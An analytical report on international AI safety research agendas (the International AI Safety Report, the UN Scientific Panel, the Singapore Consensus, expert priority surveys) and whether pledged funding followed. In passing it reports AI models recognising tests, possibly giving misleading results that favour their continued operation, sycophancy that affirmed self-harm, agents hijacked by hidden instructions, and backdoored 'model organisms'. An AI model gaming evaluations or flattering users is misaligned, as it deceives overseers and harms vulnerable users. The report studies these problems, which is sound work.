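| How common are scams, blackmail and sexual images made with AI? | Many reports of harm, but no reliable statistics | Harm well documented, but still little systematic data on how common or severe it is | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images are circulating more often |
| Do tests show how a model will behave in real use? | Tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from real ones | Testing has become harder, because more models can tell a test from real use | Leading models may also give misleading results that favour their continued operation |
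| How much can AI help someone make a biological weapon? | Some help in experiments, but real attempts need far more expertise, and much of the research is secret | Several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |

Nobody closed any of these gaps in that time. The data on scams and fake images hardly improved. This gap may be the easiest of the three to close, since police forces and online platforms could collect the figures without any scientific advance. Testing became less reliable because the models changed. On biological weapons, companies tested new models before release but could not settle the question, so they added safeguards.

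A research gap can reappear in successive editions of a report because nobody worked on it, or because the models changed faster than the research. The wording is much the same in both cases, which limits what a funder can learn from the repetition.

AI also moves too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two short updates between the editions. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), from November 2025, dealt with safeguards and risk management. Developers had found better ways to train safer models and monitor their outputs, but it was often uncertain how well these measures prevented harm. Three months later, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models during 2025. Researchers therefore had more to study, but there was little new evidence that the plans or safeguards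 worked.

Other questions disappeared from the second edition because its scope narrowed. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. After consultations, Bengio and colleagues limited the next one to "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced AI, partly to complement the new UN Panel. The dropped topics were still unresolved, but the team left them to others.

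### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN Panel originated with an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on governing AI. The advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a policy forum. Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025 with resolution 79/325.

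The Panel presents its evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. It leaves policy to governments.

An open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The UN's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each place. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men after considering their expertise, disciplines and regions, and nominations from governments.

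The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but the United States asked for one on the appointment of its members in February 2026. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned against attempts to regulate AI. Neither body can regulate, although a government might reasonably fear that shared evidence will lead to common rules. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. China voted in favour and asked the members to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills)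 as a "core issue".

Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel in a personal capacity. But after that vote, the American government's AI centre is unlikely to take its priorities from the Panel, at least openly.

The resolution left the members to work out their own procedures. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative say and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text.

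In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, governments help define the questions and approve the summaries. The AI experts can choose their own questions, which protects them from government influence but makes it easier to suspect them of favouring their own subjects. After the vote, the British representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

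### What the UN Panel could not answer

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said they wrote it in about a month and a half. Because 40 people had to agree, she described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the UN's automatic transcript.

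In the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members list examples of questions on which they could not yet reach confident conclusions:

- Will time saved on single tasks add up to growth for a whole economy?
- What will AI do to jobs, particularly for people at the start of their careers?
- How much does AI help groups other than states to misuse chemistry and biology?
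- How much energy, water and material does AI use over its full life cycle?
- What are the effects of the supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware?
- Do the existing rules, standards and codes for AI work?
- How do AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on society?

Only the question about chemistry and biology clearly belongs to AI safety research as the Singapore group defines it. Safety researchers might also claim part of the question about rules and codes, but the group's definition leaves out policy research. A government that funded all seven topics equally would spend most of the money on economics, the environment and social science.

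However, the Panel wrote more about safety than the list suggests. Elsewhere in the report, the members warn that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI and that evaluation is badly underdeveloped. The list may omit these problems because they reflect a lack of tools rather than a lack of facts. A funder who read only the section on gaps would miss them.

Some of the gaps suggest what to study. On the environment, the members point to the lack of standard measurements, so a researcher could start by designing some. On social effects, existing studies cover only single points in time, which suggests that researchers should follow the same people for years. The members are vaguer about weapons. They ask how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, but don't describe a study that could find out.

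National institutes had already reached some of the Panel's conclusions. The British institute's 2025 agenda included uplift studies, which could help answer questions like the one about weapons. The Panel also concluded that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. The Network had listed whole-system testing among its open questions five months earlier, in February 2026. The Panel's support may still help the institutes defend this work.

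Because the Panel's remit is non-military, its members left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. These include some of the most dangerous possible uses of AI, and a reader could easily mistake their absence for a judgement that they matter less.

Before the comprehensive report in 2027, the members plan to publish shorter briefs on topics such as the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. If they keep to those plans, their next publications will move further from safety as the national institutes understand it.

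### A plenary in Geneva

The Panel presented its findings on the first morning of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July. The programme allotted an hour for the presentation, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* records more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries.

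In consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs was closer to what governments had asked for. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the need to invest in countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of these is a research question, but money for computers, data and training would affect who can do research, and it could matter more to a university in Nairobi than any list of research gaps.

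Some policy experts who discussed the meeting two weeks later thought the Panel's report had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building, while others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The full report is meant to inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, the last that governments have so far agreed to hold. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, so they may still be writing reports when there is no longer a Dialogue to discuss them.

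### Do two panels do the same work twice?

The two panels' work overlaps considerably. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that both panels cover job losses, biological risks, personal autonomy, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Both also find that developers lack good ways to measure and reduce risks before they release a system.

The UN usually responds to the charge of duplication by saying that no other global scientific body deals only with AI and that the Panel, unlike a one-off report, will continue. This response is stronger against the Manushya Foundation, an advocacy group that called the Panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already cover the same subjects. Neither of those is a scientific panel on AI. The response is weaker when the Panel is compared with the International AI Safety Report, which predates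 it and has had two editions and two updates.

A better defence of having two panels is that they have different audiences and increasingly different subjects. All UN member states can question the UN Panel at the Dialogue, including the many that have no nominee on the safety report's advisory panel. After the safety report dropped the environment, the UN Panel named the environment as a gap and planned a brief on it. The division of labour is incomplete, though, because the safety report still has chapters on the labour market and human autonomy, which the UN Panel also covers.

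Repetition would also be useful if the UN Panel were checking the safety report's conclusions independently, but sometimes it borrows them. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The UN Panel cites the safety report for this idea. The UN press release then restated it, and Bengio used the phrase at the launch, but these were repetitions of the same argument.

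### The same people in several documents

Bengio chairs one panel, co-chairs the other, and helps steer the Singapore Consensus, which turns the safety report's account of the evidence into a list of research priorities. At least two other people, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, have had roles in both panels, as senior advisers to the 2026 safety report and members of the UN Panel. Some researchers who write about international cooperation on AI also help write the safety report. Ben Bucknall, who studied which research could be shared between rivals, led one of its chapters, and Scott Singer, who studied China's safety association, was in the writing group.

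Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that this kind of influence shows in the results. They saw too much about advanced AI and catastrophe and too little about the everyday harms of existing systems, and thought this mirrored the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Their complaint was that the Panel had not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell a considered judgement from the tastes of whoever was in the room. (Dignum had served on the advisory body that first proposed the Panel.)

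Ressa's account of the drafting partly answers Tucker and colleagues. If 40 experts from 37 countries had to accept every finding, no single member could insert an alarming claim. But such a rule mainly limits how strongly members can word a finding. It has much less effect on which subject comes first or gets the most pages, which is what Tucker and colleagues asked about.

The list of gaps is better evidence for the Panel's defenders. If Bengio's interest in loss of control had set the agenda, the list would probably include loss of control, but it does not. The planned briefs on the environment and child safety also suggest that he did not set the agenda. His influence is easier to see in how the co-chairs presented the report, since one of Ressa's three headlines was that control is not guaranteed. On balance, Tucker and colleagues were right about the missing method, but their claim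 about the Panel's priorities fits what the report emphasizes better than it fits the list of gaps.

Companies could influence the Panel too. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to Oweke. The UN requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the Panel's report. They also noted that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The UN is clearer about independence from governments and promises that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

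Having several roles can also blur the line between evidence and advocacy. At the launch in July, Bengio said that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. Less than three months later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told governments that uncontrolled AI was an unprecedented threat and that they had to act. Scientists are entitled to hold both positions, but a government that already distrusts the Panel may not care which role he was speaking in.

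There are also good reasons for the overlap. Few people know both the technical research and the diplomacy, and someone who works on several documents can keep their terms consistent. But a funder who wants a second opinion on the safety report's gaps would do better to ask people who worked on neither panel.

### Who has used the reports?

California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, has incident-reporting rules that draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, according to Tanner and colleagues. Participants in their discussion also said that the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) had appeared in Chinese AI law and were prompting work to track those risks. The speakers were anonymous and the summary does not name the projects, so the claim still needs to be confirmed. If it is right, the panel influenced research in China by supplying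 risk categories rather than research questions.

Ministers have mentioned the gaps in more general terms. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that efforts to manage AI's risks suffered from "significant evidence gaps" that needed attention alongside innovation, but he did not promise money to address them.

The most direct link between the safety report and new research concerns forecasting. Bengio wanted the second edition to give policymakers a clearer idea of what AI might be able to do in future, and it sets out scenarios using new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel needed evidence, and researchers produced it within a year or so. But it is unclear from the foreword who proposed or paid for the studies, and both organisations might have done the work without the panel.

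## How was the Singapore Consensus drawn up, and what does it put first?

The International AI Safety Report describes gaps in the evidence but doesn't recommend which ones researchers should close first. The Singapore Consensus is meant to provide that guidance. It is probably the closest thing to a worldwide research agenda on AI safety, since people from both American and Chinese AI companies have contributed to it. The contributors agreed on which research topics to include but not on how to rank them, so the document is a poor guide to dividing a budget.

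### From draft to published text

In 2025 a committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, prepared a consultation draft. They started from the first International AI Safety Report and at least 13 other sets of priorities, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British institute and NIST. The organisers sent the draft to everyone coming to the conference, took comments in writing and in person, and revised the text several times. The conference took place on 26 April and Singapore released *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* on 8 May, so most of the text was probably in place before the meeting.

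The 2026 edition updates the first and came about in much the same way. This time a steering committee of 14 and all the participants commented on the draft. The meeting, on 18 and 19 May, again drew more than 100 people, from 13 countries instead of 11. The text came out in July. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran the secretariat with staff from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

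The committee built the first draft from existing lists, so a researcher from OpenAI or the British institute would have found some of their employer's priorities in it. That made agreement easier to reach but also less informative.

### What the contributors agreed to

The contributors took part as individuals, and their views are not necessarily those of their employers. The writers revised the text until they thought it expressed broad agreement. Neither edition reports a vote, a rule for keeping or dropping items, or a list of objections, so readers can't tell how many contributors wanted a particular item and how many simply accepted it.

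In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported a high level of agreement on priorities but added that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise them. These statements are consistent only if "priority" means anything that deserves a place on the list.

Disagreement about an answer can also lead people to agree that the question needs research. In 2025, for example, some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI within several years, while others thought it likely. The contributors took this disagreement as a reason for more research on how to assess the risk, which both sides could support.

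The organisers also wanted to show publicly that agreement existed. Max Tegmark of MIT, who helped to plan and write the first edition, told Euronews (2025) that February's Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The organisers likewise wrote on their page about *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that they aimed to "demonstrate substantial consensus". Writers with that aim have good reason to keep an item nobody opposes, and little to gain from forcing choices that would expose disagreements.

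### Four pillars of research

The 2026 edition has four parts, which the group calls pillars. The first, risk assessment, covers how likely and how severe harms are. One question is how to estimate the worst a model could do. Testers can report only the dangerous behaviour they find, so their results tend to understate the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's own tests missed that GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Another question is how developers and outside auditors can protect their secrets from each other. Ideally, an auditor could test a model without direct access to its parameters, and the developer would not learn which tests the auditor ran.

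The development pillar covers how to build safer systems. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to learning about them later as the best methods applied after training did. Researchers want to know which other dangerous abilities developers could prevent this way. They also want to know how to design AI agents that can deal safely with agents serving someone else, which may compete with them or try to trick them.

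Research on control looks for ways to monitor AI systems in use and to intervene when they misbehave.

Societal resilience, the newest pillar, is about preparing for harms that the other three fail to prevent. One question is how outsiders can track the AI that companies use internally, often before anyone else has access to it. Bengio and colleagues suggest measuring, for instance, how much of a company's research effort comes from people and how much from AI. Another question is how to give agents reliable identities online, so that investigators can trace a harmful action to a particular agent.

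### What the 2026 edition stresses

The group singled out three subjects as critical because of developments over the previous year.

The first was misuse, which had grown sharply, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. New models had helped people find over 1,000% more flaws in some critical software. Finding more flaws helps defenders if they can repair them quickly, but otherwise it helps attackers.

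Open-weight models came next. The group estimated that they were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. A company can block dangerous requests to a model it runs itself, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

The group also stressed the problem of models recognising tests. When Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, evaluated Claude 4.6, the model's responses often mentioned that it might be in a test. They did so often enough that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned. The group wants tests that are harder for models to recognise, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to oversee other AI.

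A separate note for policymakers sorts the research into seven areas. The examples below are one priority from each.

| Policy area | One of its priorities |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tools that help defenders to repair software flaws faster |
| Biological and chemical security | Screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Removing a model's ability to create fake nude images |
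| Mental health and consumer protection | Trials of AI's effects on mental health that start small, as drug trials do |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models | Retraining a model for harm before its release, to see what it could do |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Checking that AI systems which supervise other AI are trustworthy |

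The note is more practical than the main text because a health ministry can go straight to the part about mental health. The group thinks the main obstacles to child safety, as with watermarking, are standards and adoption rather than the science, and that safeguards users can easily remove are another main obstacle.

### One year, two editions

Comparing the two editions topic by topic shows a clear pattern in what the group added and removed.

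| Topic | 2025 | 2026 | Reason the group gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph at the end of the control chapter | A pillar with three sections | More misuse and malfunctions |
| AI agents | Passages in several chapters | Three sections and a companion report | Rapid spread of more autonomous agents |
| Open-weight models | Part of a section on robustness | Own section | Smaller gap with closed models |
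| Tests that models recognise | Brief mentions | Own topic | Some models had begun to recognise tests |
| Companies' internal use of AI | No separate topic | Own topic | AI now does more research and oversight |
| Preventing others from copying a model | Own topic | No separate topic | None |
| Metrology, the science of measurement | Own section | No separate section | None |
| AI with guaranteed safety | Own section | One paragraph | None |
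| Models trained to misbehave for research | Own section | No separate section | None |

The group linked every addition in the table to something that had happened, but did not explain any of the removals.

Much of the fourth pillar, including watermarking, agent identities and tracking computing hardware, was already in the control chapter in 2025. The group moved those topics and added others, such as companies' internal use of AI and institutions for a world with many agents. Funders who compared only the chapter titles would overestimate how much the research agenda had changed.

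Not all the additions were reactions to events. Before the second meeting, Singapore's digital minister said she expected systems of several interacting agents to come up (Teo, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). They did, and these systems now have their own section. She may have predicted this from where research was heading, or the hosts may have steered the discussion toward the topic.

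The removals are harder to understand. The first edition included research on how to stop people from copying a closed model through distillation, which means training another model to imitate it. This topic was dropped even though it had apparently become more important. In 2026, IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* named distillation as one of the methods that had made AI more capable over the year. Companies that fear being copied and companies that want to learn from a competitor's model have opposite interests here, which could make the topic awkward to discuss in a joint document. But there is no evidence that anyone objected to it, and the writers may only have wanted to save space.

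The section on metrology was removed a few months after the Network added "Measurement" to its name. The section on evaluations still covers some of the same material, since it discusses whether a test measures what matters in real use.

The last row of the table, on "model organisms", may worry funders most. These are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether safety methods can detect it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a survey that found too little research of this kind. A funder who responded with a three-year grant would have found after one year that the topic no longer had a section. The research may still have been needed, but it is hard to plan work that takes longer than a year around a yearly list that gives no reasons for its removals.

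### Who contributed

The 2026 edition credits about 120 people, including the steering committee and secretariat. Around a quarter of the ordinary contributors work for organisations in Singapore.

The biggest change in contributors was on the Chinese side. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A year later, they were joined by people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the smaller company RealAI, and by two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute under the industry ministry. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers of open-weight models, is on neither list.

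Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had people on both lists. Unlike the Network's documents, the Consensus therefore brings together companies that compete directly.

National institutes were less visible the second time. Ten people from six of the Network's member bodies contributed in 2025: those of Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. In 2026 there were five people from four bodies, with nobody listed under the French or Singaporean institutes. (A researcher from Inria, a French public research body, did contribute, and the Singaporean government organised the whole event.)

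Neither edition lists a contributor from the American or Canadian institute, though officials may have attended without being credited. The only contributor from an American government office in 2025 worked for New York City, and there was none in 2026. Both countries are represented by people outside government, since many contributors work at American universities, companies and non-profits, and Bengio's institute is in Montreal. If the American centre follows the Consensus, it will be adopting priorities that its staff are not credited with helping to write.

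Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the text in English and that its contributors represent only some parts of the world. They add that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and have little say in discussions like this one.

### Could anyone budget from this list?

The main criticism of the Consensus is that it excludes too little to help anyone choose between research proposals. Besides policy research and narrow systems, it excludes only work that makes AI more powerful without making it more trustworthy, so almost any other technical proposal on the safety of general-purpose AI would fit somewhere. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is included even though the group says it is unclear how much practical value it adds.

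The note for policymakers does not solve the problem. Its seven areas contain about 35 priorities, depending on how one counts, plus five that apply to all seven areas. If a government divided $10 million equally among the 35, each would get less than $300,000. That might pay for a small project on each, but hardly for a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

The three emphasised subjects narrow the choice somewhat, but misuse alone includes hacking, biological weapons and fake sexual images, which need different experts and methods. The group does not say which of these should come first, or how to divide a budget between misuse and the problem of models recognising tests.

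A funder could try to infer priorities from how often a topic comes up in the note. Filtering training data, for example, appears under biological and chemical security, child safety and open-weight models, so funding it might help in all three areas. That is a reasonable argument for funding it, but funders have to work it out themselves, and a topic that comes up only once could still matter more.

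### What a ranking looks like

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) published *Expert Survey*, which ranks research directions, in the same month as the first edition. They noted that several good overviews of the field existed, including the Singapore Consensus, but that none had tried to rank these directions.

The survey divided technical research into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the importance and tractability of the areas they knew, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For importance, experts judged whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The two average ratings were multiplied to give each area a score out of 25.

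| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
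| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

This is much easier to use than the Consensus. A funder with $10 million can start at the top, knowing that experts thought the sum would make a difference there.

But the ranking is fragile. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and only 53 took part, so each area received about five ratings on average. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have come third. The published top 15 also includes two areas that don't meet the survey's own cut-off for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as directional.

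The choice of $10 million and two years also affects which research areas rank highest. Experts rated protecting AI systems from unauthorised access at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, because it needs more money or time. A government with $500 million might reasonably rank it near the top.

Despite these weaknesses, the survey and the 2026 Consensus have similar priorities. Both stress weapons, cyberattacks, agents, and models that may mislead their testers. The clearest difference is the survey's top priority, predicting new abilities, which the Consensus mentions only briefly. The survey also left out societal resilience almost entirely, because it covered only research on models and their immediate surroundings. It therefore can't help a funder choose between a better evaluation and a better emergency plan.

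*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower subject, the security of AI systems and of the world around them. More than 20 experts from government, industry and other organisations took part in the exercise, which produced two quite different rankings. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, and an online hub of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

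Some of the people who write rankings may also profit from the results. Standards for rigorous attack tests on AI systems came second for cost-effectiveness, and three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such tests. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this prominently, left the ranking to the experts they consulted, and had independent reviewers look for bias. Companies that contribute to the Singapore Consensus have commercial interests too, but its list is unranked, so they have less to argue about.

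### The case for a long list

Both editions justify their breadth with an engineering principle called defence in depth. Since any one safeguard can fail, developers need several layers, and researchers need to work on all of them. If everyone studied evaluations, nobody would know what to do when a dangerous model passed one. This is a good argument for doing some research on every layer, but it doesn't mean that each layer needs the same amount.

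In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's IMDA instead described the Consensus as a common language for countries that want to work together and a roadmap for universities new to the subject, including those in Southeast Asia. They also said it would change with feedback. A broad list serves these purposes better than a short one. A university in Jakarta, for example, may prefer a problem that suits its staff to joining many others on the top-ranked one.

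Breadth also makes it easier for rivals to contribute. The Singapore group emphasises areas of mutual interest. A strategy for deterring foreign governments may be the most important item for the mostly American group that Gekker and colleagues consulted, but researchers from Huawei and OpenAI could hardly have jointly endorsed it. With a stricter ranking, the Consensus might have lost some of its Chinese or American contributors, and with them much of what makes it different from other lists.

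Even a perfect ranking of research priorities would not have prevented some recent incidents. In the group's view, developers already had the methods to prevent these incidents but lacked the incentive to use them.

These arguments justify a long list but not leaving it unranked. The organisers could keep every topic and still ask participants to rate them. The main text of the 2026 edition has only 21 sections at its most detailed level. If 100 people each rated half of them, every section would get about 50 ratings, ten times the average in the survey. Separate averages for Chinese and American contributors, or for companies and universities, could show governments which priorities were shared. They would also show where contributors disagreed, which may be one reason nobody has published such ratings.

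## Did money follow the shared agendas?

Some money followed the shared agendas, but most of the traceable money went to a programme whose research questions came from a single country. In November 2024 six funders pledged more than $11 million for the Network's agenda on synthetic content. About a third was due from an American aid agency that has since closed, and there is little public evidence of what the rest paid for. The Alignment Project, a pooled fund that Britain launched in July 2025, is much better documented, with £27 million for about 60 projects. But its research questions came from the British institute, not from the Network or any other international group.

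### Where the $11 million came from

The American government announced the pledges when the Network first met and presented them as a response to the Network's new joint agenda. The list below comes from NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch.

| Funder | Pledge | Announced purpose | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8 million for one fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including some research on synthetic content | Agency closed; payment unconfirmed |
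| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content | Payment unconfirmed |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting and preventing those risks, through its AI safety institute | Payment unconfirmed |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the agenda | Payment unconfirmed |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Safeguards against harmful model outputs | Call for proposals, then 11 grants with no synthetic content in their titles |
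| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million | Support for the agenda in 2025 | Payment unconfirmed |

These sums add up to $11.27 million if the Australian and South Korean pledges are each counted for one year. Counting all four years of the South Korean pledge would bring the total to $16.67 million. The headline figure therefore understated how long the money would last.

But it overstated how much of the money was for research on synthetic content. USAID's $3.8 million was supposed to cover training, research and the use of responsible AI abroad, and synthetic content was only one part of the research. Without USAID's money, the first-year total is $7.47 million.

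Some of the rest may not have been new money. NIST wrote that Australia "is investing" its share, which could describe a programme that was already running. The AI Safety Fund had existed for a year, so it was probably promising to earmark part of the money it already had. The Knight Foundation, which is best known for supporting journalism, made the larger of the two charitable pledges that mentioned the agenda.

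The unconfirmed pledges may still have been paid, since a science agency or a foundation can spread such a sum over several grants without mentioning the announcement again. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a funder kept its pledge or forgot it, and the Network does not appear to have published any account of the six.

### What happened to the American money

USAID made the largest first-year pledge and had the shortest time to spend it. NIST used the word "designating" for the money, which suggests that the agency had set it aside but had not necessarily signed any contracts.

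Two months later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump froze foreign aid and ordered a review. By the time the review ended in March, the government had eliminated about 5,200 of USAID's 6,200 programmes, according to ABC News' *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete*. The agency stopped delivering aid on 1 July, as Interaksyon's *As USAID stops foreign aid* (2025) reported, and the State Department took over what was left.

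More than four in five programmes ended, so the $3.8 million probably went the same way, though no public record seems to settle it. Even specialists have had trouble following individual awards. When the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, compared the cancelled awards with the government's public database of foreign aid, about two thirds of them matched nothing. (Those awards held only a third of the money.)

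If USAID did cancel the programme, the agenda may not have lost much research. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* reports that the agency had already committed to promoting responsible AI and involving developing countries in an AI plan it adopted in May 2022. It might have spent much of the $3.8 million in a similar way without the Network.

The other five funders could still reach the headline total without USAID. If they pay in full, and South Korea keeps paying for four years, they will have spent $12.87 million.

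### How a pledge on synthetic content became a call about agents

The AI Safety Fund is the only one of the six whose next steps are easy to follow. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. (The Forum is an association of AI companies.)

On 16 December 2024, less than a month after the pledge, the fund invited researchers to apply for grants of up to $500,000. AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) lists five topics, the fifth of which is how to authenticate synthetic media. Applicants could, for example, test whether watermarks survive attempts at "adversarial removal, tampering, and forgery" in images, audio, video and text. The Network's published agenda later used almost the same phrase, probably because the fund had seen the outline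 or because the same experts had advised the fund and the Network.

The other four topics were all about AI agents, and reviewers had to judge a proposal's impact by whether it would make interactions with agents more secure or help to evaluate agents' safety. An excellent plan for watermarking photographs would have had trouble scoring well. The fund also accepted only technical research on the most advanced models, which ruled out studies of how fake images spread or affect public trust.

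A year later the fund announced 11 grants worth over $5 million in total, chosen from more than 100 proposals submitted to its calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, and agents and synthetic content. The titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* cover monitors for scheming agents, biological threats made from proteins, and how well people work with AI tools in cybersecurity. None mentions synthetic content, watermarks or authentication.

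A title can leave out part of a project, so one or two grants may include some work on fake media. But the average grant was about $450,000, so a $1 million pledge should have paid for about two whole projects, and there is no sign in the list of two projects on fake media.

The fund had pledged to support the agenda by "focusing on safeguards" that reduce the risks that model outputs pose to security and public safety. Several of the biosecurity and cybersecurity projects fit that description. The pledge was broad enough that the fund could keep it without funding any research on the subject the pledge was meant to advance.

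This may have an ordinary explanation, such as a lack of good proposals. The organisation that ran the fund also announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over mid-process. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles, but does not name synthetic content as one of them.

### The agenda came out eight months after the pledges

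When the funders made their pledges, the Network had only outlined its agenda. It published the full text later, in July 2025, so the funders can't have been responding to the agenda's detailed questions.

They may have been responding to the American institute instead. In October 2024, five weeks before the launch, it had called on public and private funders to support research on synthetic content and invited ideas for directing money to the subject (US AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*). Officials who need an announcement for a big meeting have good reason to ask funders what they can offer, and funders have good reason to offer something they already planned. The pledges could have come about this way, but it is equally possible that the call persuaded some funders to add money.

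Australia and Canada led the writing of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), which lists 15 suggested topics across four research areas.

- How can developers test and improve the safeguards in their models? One topic is whether fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular use, removes its safeguards by accident. Another is how to stop models from making fake intimate images. Companies do much of this work, and the members wanted more of it from independent academics.
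- How well do current methods of showing where content came from actually work? A watermark that is hard to remove might also let strangers track the person who made the image.
- How does synthetic content spread, and what does it do to public trust? Researchers might study whether people could misuse labels to discredit genuine photographs.
- What could improve the existing methods? Watermarks in text do not survive translation, for example, and detection tools are more likely to flag essays by people writing in their second language.

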